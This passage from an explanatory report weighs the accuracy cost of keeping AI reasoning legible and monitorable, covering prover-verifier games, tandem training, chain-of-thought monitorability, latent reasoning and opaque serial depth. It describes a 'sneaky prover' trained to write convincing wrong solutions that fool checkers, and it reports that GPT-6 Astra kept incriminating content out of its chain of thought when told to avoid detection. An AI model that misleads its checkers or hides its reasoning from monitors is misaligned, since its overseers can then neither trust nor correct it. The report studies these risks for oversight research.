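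Chen and colleagues argue that their ordered list greatly reduces the effort of checking, which would grow only as the logarithm of the number of concepts K. They assume that a person works down the list level by level and stops once the answer is right, which requires her to recognise the right answer. If each level doubles the number of concepts, logarithmic growth also requires the chance of needing another level to halve each time. On CUB, they estimate that this chance falls only to 0.96 of its previous value at each level. By their formula, effort would then grow roughly as K^0.95 with doubling levels, which is hardly better than checking everything.

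Evidence from other tasks is mixed. On AwA2, Galliamov and colleagues report that a penalised model averages 91.5% accuracy across different numbers of corrected concept groups, compared with 87.8% without corrections and 89.3% for the unconstrained network. On CUB, the same average is 65.6%, below the model's uncorrected 72.7%, although they describe accuracy as rising steadily with each correction. These CUB results can't all describe the same set-up, which makes the AwA2 result harder to rely on.

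A model can also benefit from corrections even if it didn't use the concepts much before. Espinosa Zarlenga applied the extra training term to an ordinary network with no bottleneck and no penalty for wrong concept scores. Replacing 22 of the network's internal numbers with the true concept values then raised its accuracy.

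## Training solvers to write solutions that weaker checkers can verify

Requiring that a weaker checker can verify a solution restricts only the solution a model writes, whereas a concept bottleneck restricts what the model can compute. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) prints two solutions to a school problem in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The correct one finds the father's age by computing 3 × 3 = 9 and then 5 × 9 = 45. The other, from a model rewarded for writing convincing wrong solutions, computes 3 × 5 = 15 and then 5 × 15 = 75. They look equally tidy, so a hurried reader could easily accept either.

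*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in training a model to write legible solutions. The paper counts a model's solutions as legible if readers accept the correct ones and aren't fooled by similar-looking wrong ones. The researchers found that training for legibility reduced accuracy compared with training for correct answers alone. They call this loss the legibility tax, a term they credit to a 2022 essay by Jan Leike, one of the paper's authors.

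### The prover-verifier game

The training method adapts a game that Cem Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021. A large language model, the prover, writes solutions. A much smaller one, the verifier, reads a problem and a solution and scores how likely the solution is to be correct.

The prover is a single network that plays one of two roles, depending on its instructions. Training rewards the helpful prover for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and the sneaky prover for incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, whichever prover wrote them. Without the sneaky prover, the verifier might learn that neatly laid-out solutions are usually right, and the helpful prover would then learn to lay out its solutions neatly. Once the sneaky prover writes neat solutions that are wrong, layout no longer helps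 the verifier, so it has to rely on something else.

The training aims for two properties. In the notation below, x is a problem, h(x) is the helpful prover's solution, and v(x, z) is the verifier's score, between 0 and 1, for a solution z.

- Completeness: for every problem x, h(x) is correct and v(x, h(x)) = 1.
- Soundness: for every problem x and every prover s of the same class, if s(x) is incorrect then v(x, s(x)) = 0.

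A verifier that accepts everything isn't sound, and one that rejects everything isn't complete. Real models only approximate both properties.

Kirchner and colleagues used school maths problems with known answers, so a program could decide which solutions were correct. Each round of training goes as follows:

1. The verifier trains on a mixture of solutions from the original prover and from the provers of earlier rounds, half of them correct and half incorrect.
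2. The prover trains by reinforcement learning in both roles against this verifier, which no longer changes. In the main runs, this stops when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as high as the helpful prover's correct ones.
3. The new solutions join the mixture for the next verifier. Both models go back to their starting weights, and the next round begins.

The reward that worked best depends on V′, a solution's score minus the average score of the same prover's solutions to the same problem. If V′ is positive, the reward is V′ for a solution that fits the prover's role and −V′ for one that doesn't. If V′ is zero or negative, the reward is −1.

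Suppose the helpful prover writes four solutions with V′ values of 2 (correct), 0.5 (wrong), −0.5 (correct) and −2 (wrong). The rewards are 2, −0.5, −1 and −1. The correct solution with a below-average score earns less than the wrong one with an above-average score. Kirchner and colleagues wanted this ordering because it puts being convincing ahead of being correct. It might also be one source of the lost accuracy, since training pushes the prover away from some correct solutions. Another reward, which always ranked solutions that fit the role above those that didn't, worked worse. With that reward, the two roles developed styles so distinct that a very small model could tell them apart, so a verifier could rely on the style instead of finding the mistake.

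### What the equilibrium theorem assumes

In the game, the verifier commits to a way of scoring that takes into account the prover's best response. At equilibrium, neither can gain by changing. Kirchner and colleagues prove that such an equilibrium is necessary and sufficient for completeness and soundness if the prover can be any fixed rule that assigns a solution to each problem.

The proof rules out two situations as equilibria by showing that a prover could get a higher reward by changing its strategy. If the verifier gave any wrong solution a score above zero, the sneaky prover could get a higher reward by submitting it. If the helpful prover got a problem wrong, it could get a higher reward by switching to a correct solution, because the theoretical reward ranks every correct solution above every wrong one.

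This prover can write a correct solution to every problem, including problems that no real model can solve. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that real language models are more limited and partly random, and that training is not guaranteed to find an equilibrium.

The proof also assumes that the verifier can reach zero error. A verifier that could produce every correct answer itself would meet this assumption, and it could accept "Answer: 45" with no working. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a person could follow the solutions. If the game produces legible solutions in practice, it is probably because the verifier is too weak to solve the problems by itself and needs the steps.

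### The accuracy lost in OpenAI's experiment

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained the same prover with a reward only for correct final answers. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible even when the answer was right.

The researchers then gave solutions to 75 contractors, who had 45 seconds to decide whether each was correct. After excluding four contractors who did no better than chance, they had almost 16,000 judgements. According to OpenAI, the contractors made nearly twice as many errors on highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones. They also took longer. Their accuracy fell most on problems the model often got wrong, which are the ones where checking is most useful.

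Over successive rounds of the game, the helpful prover became more accurate, and the contractors judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as legible as the starting model's, but it was still less accurate than the prover trained for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) interprets the results as showing an accuracy of about 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the one trained for correctness, which makes the helpful prover's error rate about twice as high. OpenAI reports that the game achieved half the accuracy gain of correctness training, which would mean that the starting model solved about 40% of the problems.

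This is good evidence that the two goals conflicted in this experiment, but the size of the gap is less certain. Longer solutions take longer to read, so the 45-second limit may have caused some of the contractors' errors. The human test also left out problems for which a prover's 128 sampled solutions were all correct or all incorrect, around a third of the total in each round. The researchers could also have stopped the correctness training earlier, when the prover was less accurate but easier to follow. They knew of no principled way to choose that moment, so the 20-point gap compares two end points and doesn't show how accuracy and legibility trade off between them.

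The game also produces a model, the sneaky prover, that is good at writing convincing wrong solutions. Its early attempts contained obvious mistakes, and its later ones contained a single subtle flaw. Contractors seemed to spot the errors less often as the rounds went on. That result comes from a pilot study in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, so tiredness or practice could have affected it.

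### How weak the verifier should be

Kirchner and colleagues measured the size of each verifier by the computation used in its initial training, relative to the prover's.

| Verifier's share of the prover's compute | Result |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Unstable training, weak provers, poor legibility |
| 1/1,000 to about 1/60 | Stable training, similar behaviour across the range |
| Equal | Accurate provers, poor legibility, verifier no more robust in later rounds |

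Within the workable range, larger verifiers were harder to exploit. The researchers trained new sneaky provers to attack each verifier. After the initial round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against a verifier 1/100 the prover's size, but some kept succeeding until round 4 against a verifier 1/1,000 the prover's size.

A very small verifier may be unable to check the solutions at all. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that when the verifier is the same size as the prover, a sneaky prover can more easily predict its mistakes because the two models are alike. A verifier that can solve the problems unaided also doesn't much need clear steps, which would fit the gap in the theorem. They can't rule out that better training settings would have made both verifier sizes work, and the human judgements for the equal-sized verifier come from the flawed pilot study.

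### Writing the solution together with a weaker model

Tandem training replaces the verifier with a weaker co-author. In *Tandem Training for Language Models*, West, Anderson and colleagues (2025) had two models write each solution together. After each word, a coin toss decides whether the stronger "senior" or the weaker "junior" writes the next one. A program checks the final answer, and only the senior is trained on the result. If the senior starts an argument the junior can't continue, the pair will probably fail, so the reward favours solutions the junior can continue.

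Both models were versions of Llama-2-7b, a small language model from 2023. The senior had trained on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and solved 39% of the test problems, compared with 24% for the junior. It had also learned that dataset's notation, which repeats each calculation between double angle brackets. Within 20 training updates, the share of its solutions using the notation fell from 99% to zero, and its accuracy fell to 33%. With more training, accuracy settled around 30%.

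Most of that loss probably came from the simple learning method. When West and colleagues trained the senior alone with the same method, the senior kept the notation, but its accuracy still fell from 40% to 34%. They then changed the method so that the senior also learned from failed attempts and gave less weight to the junior's words. Accuracy stayed at around 40%, and the notation still disappeared.

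The notation is a poor measure of legibility, though it is easy to count, because it repeats each calculation in a clean form that could help somebody checking the arithmetic. Its disappearance shows that the senior adapted to the junior, but not that the senior's solutions became easier to check.

In *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tried the method on competition maths with a more recent model, Qwen3-4B. The junior was a frozen copy of the senior from before training. With four attempts per problem, the tandem-trained senior solved 54.85% of the problems alone and an ordinarily trained senior solved 55.56%. The difference is well within the error margins of about 2 points each. When each senior alternated reasoning steps with the junior, the tandem pair kept 99.8% of the senior's solo score and the ordinary pair kept 94.3%. The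 measurable loss from tandem training here was about a fifth more training time, 9.4 hours instead of 7.8.

This study also includes the early-stopping comparison that OpenAI's study lacks. Ordinary training, stopped at the same step as the tandem run, gave 53.14% accuracy, and the junior predicted that model's text slightly better than the tandem senior's. By that measure of legibility, stopping early worked about as well as tandem training. The tandem senior had a clearer advantage in the handoffs, where the early-stopped model kept 95.2% of its score.

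Jiao and colleagues caution that a successful handoff doesn't prove that the junior understood the senior's reasoning. The junior may have corrected mistakes or worked out part of the answer on its own. Neither tandem study tested people, so making reasoning legible to a human reader may reduce accuracy even though making it legible to a small model did not.

### Rewarding correct steps

A reward based only on the final answer gives the same score to a ten-step solution with one slip that changes the answer and a solution that is wrong throughout. It also gives full marks to a solution in which two mistakes cancel out. Scoring each step gives the model more information about where it went wrong.

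Training solvers to write solutions that weaker checkers can verify could also make those solutions more accurate. West and colleagues describe earlier research, including *Let's Verify Step by Step* by Lightman and colleagues (2023), as showing that supervising intermediate reasoning can make solutions both more accurate and easier to audit.

The steps need labels, though. Kirchner and colleagues call Lightman's human supervision expensive, while their own game needs only final answers. As with the concept labels in Koh and colleagues' knee experiment, a model trained on step labels also gets information that an answer-only model doesn't. Outperforming that model doesn't show that readable steps can be required without hurting performance, because the same labels might also help a model that didn't have to write out its steps.

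### Solving first and translating afterwards

In OpenAI's experiment, the prover's reasoning was also the solution that people checked. Kirchner and colleagues note that requiring this text to be legible may have limited how well the prover could solve problems, so they may have overestimated the loss. They suggest that one model could solve the problem without having to be legible and another could rewrite the result for a reader, though the first model's reasoning could then remain unreadable.

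Kim and Lee trained a solver only to get correct answers, then froze it. They gave each problem and the solver's solution to a translator, which rewrote the solution. They rewarded the faithful translator for convincing solutions that kept the solver's answer. They rewarded the sneaky translator for convincing solutions with a wrong answer, and told it the true answer so that it could avoid giving that answer.

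Kim and Lee also changed the definition of completeness. Kirchner's version requires the prover to be right about everything, which mixes the ability to solve problems with the ability to explain them. Kim and Lee's version only requires the verifier to accept translations whose answers are correct. They prove that equilibria of this game correspond to translators that keep the solver's answer and satisfy completeness and soundness. Their proof, too, relies on a verifier that can classify every solution perfectly.

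The solver and the translators were versions of Llama-2-7b-chat, and the verifier was a smaller model, Qwen2-1.5B. Kim and Lee tested them on 1,024 school maths problems.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| Kim and Lee's version of the original game | 22.3% |

The 22.3% is a weak baseline, so the gap between the original game's loss of almost 35 points and translation's loss of a tenth of a point shouldn't be taken at face value. The baseline prover had to write the checkable proof without reasoning first, while the translator could start from a finished solution. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be another main cause of the loss. They also stopped the baseline at round 4 but ran their own method for eight rounds. In West and colleagues' tests, Llama-2-7b-chat with no further training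 solved 24% of GSM8K when the prompt included two worked examples. The test sets differ, but 22.3% is still unimpressive for a trained prover. OpenAI's 20-point gap is a better guide to what the original game loses, because it was measured with much stronger models and human readers.

### Whether translation removes the tax

The 56.9% shows that the translator preserves the solver's answers, which it did on 99.8% of the test problems. This is expected because its prompt includes the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it. A program that copied the solver's text unchanged would preserve 100% of the answers. To show that the tax has gone, researchers would also need evidence that the translations are easier to check. Kim and Lee ran no human tests and report only that the translations generally became shorter and more structured.

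One of the printed examples gives reason to doubt that this training makes solutions easier for a reader to check. The problem asks how many books a library lent in total if it lent 42 yesterday and three times as many today. The trained solver computes 3 × 42 = 126 and then 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds, the faithful translator states that the library lent 42 books yesterday, computes 126 for today, and answers 168 without adding the two. The sneaky translator gives the same two numbers and answers 126. Both omit the addition that would show which answer is right, so the reader has to do it, and the solver's original was easier to check. One example doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show that this training can produce a solution without a step the reader needs, and the reward doesn't directly require that step.

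A faithful translator also keeps the solver's mistakes. The solver was wrong on 43% of the problems, and the translator has to write up each of those wrong answers. Kim and Lee's reward discourages it from making these solutions too convincing, but the reader must still be able to reject them.

Translation works only if a checkable solution exists and the translator can find it. For school arithmetic, the solver's working usually contains one. If a solver reaches its answer by recognising a pattern, the translator has to construct an argument that the solver never made. Kirchner and colleagues give the example of face recognition, which people do easily but can hardly justify in words. Kumar and colleagues also suspected this.

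The tax may then reappear as correct answers that nobody can use because nobody can check them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a solver gets 80% of problems right and the translator can write a checkable solution for three quarters of those. A person who accepts only what she can check gets the right answer 60% of the time. She loses 20 points relative to the solver's accuracy, the same as if she had used a legible prover that was right on 60% of problems.

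Even a correct and checkable translation may not describe how the solver found its answer. This hardly matters in mathematics, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how it was found. But a solver might grade an x-ray "severe" based on the make of the scanner, and a translator might justify the grade by pointing to a bone spur and a narrowed joint. The radiologist can confirm the grade by finding both on the x-ray. She won't learn that the solver relies on the scanner, so she won't expect it to fail when the hospital buys a new one.

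### Checks that a person can carry out

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) studies what a person needs in order to accept a claim without seeing how a model produced it. In the paper's method, a reviewer asks the model for one detail at a time and checks it. She rejects the claim as soon as a check fails and accepts it after enough checks have passed. The method depends on knowing how likely each check is to expose a false claim, no matter how the model answers.

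A weaker checker can verify some claims very reliably. To check a claimed product of two large tables of numbers, the checker can multiply both sides by a random list of zeros and ones and compare the results. A wrong product passes this check at most half of the time, so it passes five independent checks at most once in 32.

Other claims can't be checked with such a shortcut. Suppose a conference organiser wants to confirm that a schedule meets 20 requirements, and only one of them is broken. If she checks one at random, she has a 5% chance of finding the problem. To reduce the chance of missing it to 5%, she would have to check 19 of the 20, which is almost as much work as checking them all. So a model that can solve a problem may still be unable to give a solution that takes little work to check.

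People also make mistakes when they check. If the organiser carries out each check correctly 95% of the time, and any mistake makes a correct schedule look wrong, a correct schedule passes all five checks only 77% of the time. More checks catch more false claims but also reject more true ones. Zhang and colleagues identify conditions under which several small checks are reliable enough but one large check requiring the same total effort is not. However, they assume the figures for human effort and error. In their simulations, a second language model replaced the reviewer and questioned answers to difficult test questions. The answers it accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others.

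## Keeping written reasoning readable

A language model writes its chain of thought for its own use, whereas it writes a solution for someone else to read. Unlike prover-verifier training, rewarding only correct answers does nothing to keep the chain of thought readable.

### Why the working starts out in ordinary language

A language model runs its layers once for every token (a word or part of a word) it writes. As Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, even the most advanced models can't solve a complex problem in one run. If the model writes down an intermediate result, the next run can start from it.

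The essay *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* compares written reasoning to scratch paper. Someone multiplying 8,734 by 6,892 in her head has to remember that 8,734 × 2 is 17,468 while she works out the next product. If she writes that number down, she doesn't have to remember it.

The model writes its notes in English (or Chinese, or another human language) because, before any reinforcement learning, it learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text written by people. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, call the result a "natural language prior". To predict what people write after "bone spur", the model has to use the phrase roughly as they do, so when it later writes "bone spur" in its notes, the phrase should mean roughly what a radiologist would take it to mean.

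### What rewarding answers does to the text

Reinforcement learning adds a different incentive. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and three reach the right answer. Training makes everything the model wrote in those three attempts more likely, including a stray foreign word or an abbreviation nobody else would understand. Odd wording may persist by accident if it had no effect on the answer, and it will appear more often in later attempts if it helped.

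OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) points out that limits on a model's time or tokens encourage it to reason less in its text. The model may then do more of its reasoning inside its layers, so the chain of thought could be written entirely in good English and still leave out much of the reasoning.

The reasoning written by OpenAI's model o3 can be oddly worded. One published excerpt contains the phrase "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* reports that o3 drifted furthest from ordinary language and that OpenAI's later models GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 became steadily more legible. The essay presents this as a sign that OpenAI deliberately corrected the problem. The later models were also more capable, so more readable reasoning did not prevent progress, but this does not show whether they would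 have been even more capable without the correction.

Such a correction does no harm if the odd words were noise, and it may even save tokens. But if they were a useful shorthand, the model has to use more tokens for the same reasoning or make more mistakes.

Reinforcement learning seems to have had a modest effect on readability so far. OpenAI tracked monitorability, meaning how well an overseer can predict properties of a model's behaviour, over two of its large training runs. Monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little. Two runs are not many, and OpenAI says much larger ones could still reduce monitorability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect chains of thought to stay fairly readable as long as reinforcement learning shapes them less than the original training on human text did.

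### Paying a model to keep to one language

The most direct remedy is to reward readable text. The Chinese developer DeepSeek did a limited version of this when training its reasoning model R1. It rewarded the model for keeping to one language and reported a small loss of performance.

The accuracy a model loses under such a reward depends partly on the reward's size. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model earns 1 for a correct answer, plus 0.1 times the share of its words that are in English. A model that writes half in English and half in Chinese, and is right 80% of the time, earns 0.80 + 0.05 = 0.85 on average. If writing only in English lowers its accuracy to 77%, it earns 0.77 + 0.10 = 0.87, so training moves it towards English and accuracy falls by 3 points. If writing only in English lowered its accuracy to 74%, it would earn 0.84, and it would keep mixing the languages. With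 this reward, training will never remove the Chinese if doing so lowers accuracy by more than 5 points. A small measured loss may therefore mean that readable reasoning has little effect on accuracy, or that the reward for it was small.

Keeping to one language is also only a small part of readability. The phrase from o3 is made entirely of English words and would earn the full language reward. DeepSeek's result is evidence that a very basic requirement lowers performance only slightly, but it isn't a good estimate of the loss from requiring text that an overseer can follow and rely on.

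### A smaller model that thinks for longer

OpenAI built 13 evaluations of whether a monitor, usually another language model, can work out what a model did. This is a more demanding test than checking the language of the text. For example, researchers gave the model a mathematics problem with only a few possible solution methods and asked the monitor which steps the model had used. In almost every setting, monitors did substantially better when they could read the chain of thought than when they saw only the model's actions and final output. They also did better when the model thought for longer.

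To see how size affects this, OpenAI trained models whose computation in initial training varied about a hundredfold. It then trained them all with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks, and ran each at several levels of reasoning effort. A larger model does more computation for each token, so it has more opportunity to reason without writing anything down. OpenAI found that a small model thinking for a long time could match a large model thinking briefly, and was easier to monitor. It calls what a developer gives up by switching to the small model a "monitorability tax".

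The computation needed to generate a token grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights in the model.

| Choice | Weights | Tokens written | Relative computation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, brief reasoning | 100 billion | 1,000 | 1 | 70% |
| Small model, long reasoning | 20 billion | 10,000 | 2 | 70% |
| Large model, longer reasoning | 100 billion | 2,000 | 2 | 73% |

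A developer who switches from the first row to the second gets the same accuracy but uses twice the computation. If the developer has that much computation available anyway, the relevant comparison is between the second row and the third, and the tax is 3 points of accuracy. OpenAI uses "tax" for both the extra computation and the lost accuracy. In the second comparison, it describes the loss of capability as small and the gain in monitorability as large.

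Like OpenAI's analysis, the table leaves out waiting time. A model writes its tokens one after another, so even if the small model wrote each token five times as fast, its 10,000 tokens would take twice as long as the large model's 1,000. The delay could rule out the small model for a customer-service line but would hardly matter for a report that a hospital needs by the next morning.

OpenAI trained each model only once, and one of the medium-sized models was far from the trend, so some of the differences could be due to chance. OpenAI also tested capability on tasks similar to the training tasks. A smaller model might lose more on unfamiliar problems, which would make the tax larger than the one measured here.

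Asking the model follow-up questions may provide some of the same benefit with less computation. After the model had answered, OpenAI asked it questions such as whether it had used a hint, and gave the monitor the resulting chain of thought. In results OpenAI describes as preliminary, this improved monitorability, especially for models that had thought only briefly. A developer could ask follow-ups only about answers that somebody wants to inspect. If a follow-up takes as much computation as the original answer and 5% of answers get one, total computation rises by 5%, compared with 100% for the small model in the table.

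### What a model could gain by not writing words

So far the model still reasons through text. In latent reasoning, it instead passes vectors (long lists of internal numbers) from one step to the next.

Reasoning in vectors is attractive because a token carries very little information. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe an example model with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, so each token conveys at most log₂(151,936), or about 17 bits. The same model's internal vectors each contain 2,048 numbers, which at 16 bits per number can hold up to 32,768 bits, about 1,900 times as much. A model would not use all of that capacity, but it could, for instance, keep several half-finished ideas in one vector instead of having to pick one to put into words.

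The comparison is less lopsided than this in an ordinary transformer, the design behind most current language models. When the model writes a new token, each layer can also use internal numbers from earlier tokens, but only those computed by earlier layers. The last layer's results can reach the first layer only as a written token, a restriction that latent reasoning removes.

Two designs let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it out. Continuous-thought models feed the last layer's vector directly back in as the next input, and may take many such steps before writing a word. Looped transformers run a block of layers several times in a row on the same token, each time starting from the block's previous output. A looped model can still write a chain of thought, but it does more unwritten computation before each token.

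Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future*, reports that in some studies looped transformers matched standard ones while using 50% to 90% less computing power. Taken at face value, these figures imply that a developer who refused to use looping would need two to ten times as much computing power for the same performance. But Kahn doesn't name the studies or say how large the models were, or whether the savings came in training or in use.

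It is also unclear how looping would save computation. A block of 8 layers that runs four times does as much arithmetic as 32 separate layers, although it needs memory for only 8 layers' weights. To save computation, the looped model has to reach the same accuracy with fewer layer runs in total. If looping doubles the work per token, the model has to finish in fewer than half as many tokens. Comparing models with the same number of weights would favor the looped one, because it would do more arithmetic. A fair test of how much efficiency is lost by keeping reasoning readable would give both models the same total computation, including what they use to generate the chain of thought.

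A model that reasons in words can learn from the vast number of arguments people have written down. There is no comparable collection of arguments in vectors, so a model that uses latent reasoning has to learn to reason in vectors without such examples.

### Counting the steps between readable words

Although the gain from latent reasoning is hard to determine, researchers can now measure how much reasoning a design could hide. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind call this measure opaque serial depth. It is the length of the longest chain of calculations, each depending on the one before, that a model can carry out without passing through something a person can read.

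The steps are counted by breaking the network into simple operations that take at most two numbers each. For example, a unit with four inputs takes four steps. It multiplies each input by a weight, which counts as one step because the multiplications can happen at the same time. Adding the four products in pairs takes two more steps, and applying a simple function to the sum takes another. Doubling the number of inputs adds only one step, so widening a layer adds little depth, while each extra layer adds all of its own steps.

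For Google's Gemma 3 models, with tokens counted as readable, they calculated these upper bounds, where T is the length of the text in tokens:

| Model | Formula | Depth at maximum length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many weights as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Doubling the length of the text adds at most 20 steps. An ordinary transformer that needs a longer chain of reasoning than this has to write some of it down.

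Other designs can have much greater depth. For a transformer with L layers and vectors of D numbers, the depth grows in proportion to L(log T + log D). If the model instead takes K continuous-thought steps that nobody can read, the depth is multiplied by K. With 1,000 such steps, the bound for Gemma 3 1B would rise from 4,490 to about 4.5 million. If a model can store vectors in a lasting memory and keep working on them across conversations, the depth has no bound in terms of the model's size.

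Looping comes in between. If a model has 40 layers and runs 20 of them four times, its depth is roughly that of a model with 20 + 80 = 100 layers, or 2.5 times the original. A developer can choose how large to make this increase, and the model still has to write a token at the end of each full pass through its layers.

Efficiency and readability don't always conflict on this measure. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token uses only some of the weights in a layer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ran their automatic calculator on one such model, with 91 billion weights of which about 11 billion are active at a time, and got a depth of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that developers have at least one way to save computation without adding hidden reasoning.

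The measure depends heavily on what counts as readable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that this takes judgement. Intermediate vectors are sometimes readable. DiffusionGemma, for example, drafts many tokens at once and revises them over several passes, carrying a vector from one pass to the next. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) concludes that the model keeps most of the transparency of an ordinary chain of thought, partly because its design pulls that vector towards the vectors that stand for words. The paper warns that a large amount of reinforcement learning on outcomes could undo this transparency. The model's depth would then have to be counted differently, even though its design hadn't changed.

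In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), Sheffield, Westover and colleagues propose a stricter standard for what counts as a readable point. The standard can be applied before training, using the design and the training plan, and ordinary later training doesn't change the result. They find that the opaque serial depth of openly released models mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. Their employer, the research organisation Redwood Research, wants AI companies to publish such figures. Its *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) suggests that companies express a secret model's depth as a multiple of an open model's, to avoid revealing the design.

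Depth limits how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down, but a model may use very little of that capacity. Redwood Research therefore also suggests testing how well a model performs when it isn't allowed to write any working. If a new design improves that score much more than it improves overall performance, the model is probably doing more of its reasoning unwritten. Neither measure is enough to work out how much performance a developer would give up to keep reasoning readable, because the developer would still need to know how much the extra depth improves performance.

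### The drop in GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, it said the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection, so they are a poor guide to how much monitorability fell in ordinary use. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions.

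The decrease in monitorability doesn't seem to come only from Astra writing less. The model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports significantly lower monitorability than Sol's "across most output token lengths". In some tests, OpenAI found the later GPT-6.2 Astra even harder to monitor than GPT-6 Astra, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

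Many people blamed the architecture, because the technology publication The Information had just reported that Astra uses looping. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that monitoring might well get harder, but for reasons that don't depend on such changes. Kahn reports that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said they had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible.

OpenAI's later research supports part of this. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) reports that as models get better at predicting text, they also get better at reasoning without writing anything down. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can also give a model more control over its chain of thought. None of this requires looping. But the paper also found that some architecture changes improve unwritten reasoning, so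 it doesn't rule out looping as a contributor to Astra's decline.

Astra is more capable than Sol and harder to monitor, but that doesn't show that OpenAI got a better model by giving up monitorability. The two models differ in many other ways, and the extra capability might have come from changes that had no effect on monitorability. To measure how much capability a model loses by staying monitorable, OpenAI would have to train two versions that differ only in the constraint, as Koh and colleagues did with their image networks. One could be Astra without looping, trained and run with the same total computation. The safety overview gives no such measurement.

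OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's tool use by outside customers for misaligned behaviour, and says that this takes significant computation. Not all of that computation can be attributed to keeping reasoning readable, because a developer would need monitoring even if the model's reasoning were perfectly readable. But in OpenAI's 2025 tests, monitors generally did better when they were larger or thought for longer, and extra thinking helped them more when they could see the chain of thought. A developer who saves computation with a less readable model may therefore have to use some of it on a stronger monitor, which will benefit less from each additional token of thinking.

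## Estimating whether the cost grows with capability

GPT-6 Astra was more capable and harder to monitor than its predecessor, but two models are too few to establish a trend. Anyone who wants to require readable AI systems for years to come needs to know whether the requirement will reduce performance more once those systems are better than people. Some researchers expect the loss to grow then, and others expect it to stay small.

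### Olah's curve

Chris Olah, who studies the internals of neural networks and was then at OpenAI, expected readability to fall, recover and fall again as models get stronger. *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) gives Hubinger's understanding of the reasoning, which Olah commented was pretty accurate. Very simple models such as linear regression are easy to read. Somewhat stronger models are harder to read because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and rely on confused approximations. More capacity makes the concepts crisper. For example, Olah said that InceptionV1, an image classifier, is easier to interpret than the older and weaker AlexNet. He expected this trend to continue until models are about as good as people, after which their concepts would stay crisp but become alien.

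For example, a network that grades knees better than any radiologist might use a texture in the bone that no radiologist has noticed. Restricting the network to bone spurs and joint narrowing would then reduce its accuracy in a way that it didn't when networks were worse than radiologists.

The second fall could be gradual. A commenter on Hubinger's post asked about AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go. Olah called his answer wild speculation, but he thought the program must have abstractions that human players lack. He hoped people could still understand them with effort, and he expected further progress to bring abstractions that are extremely useful but take longer and longer to learn. Hubinger thinks the fall might not happen at all if the person trying to understand the model has AI assistance.

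The evidence for the curve is thin. It comes from image classifiers, but the last part of the curve concerns systems that outperform people. In a later comment, Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, doubted even the rising part. When researchers search widely for the image that most strongly activates a unit in a network, they get bizarre, unrecognizable pictures, so they may be wrong about what the unit represents.

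The curve also describes how readable an ordinary network is, not how much accuracy a constrained one loses. An alien concept widens the accuracy gap only if it carries information about the answer that the named concepts lack. If some combination of spurs, narrowing and swelling predicts the grade as well as the unnoticed texture does, the constrained model loses no accuracy.

### The case for convergence

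John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, has proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that the structure of the world makes certain concepts useful to any good predictor. For example, predicting how hard a gas will push on a piston requires its temperature and volume but not the position of every molecule. People and networks that predict well should therefore end up using the same kind of summaries. If most useful concepts are like this, systems more capable than people will still largely share people's concepts, and a bottleneck will reduce their performance only slightly.

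But a concept can be natural even if no human has thought of it yet. Entropy was a useful summary of a gas long before physicists defined it in the nineteenth century. A capable system might converge on concepts that people will only discover later, and until then a model limited to human concepts would do worse than one that could use them.

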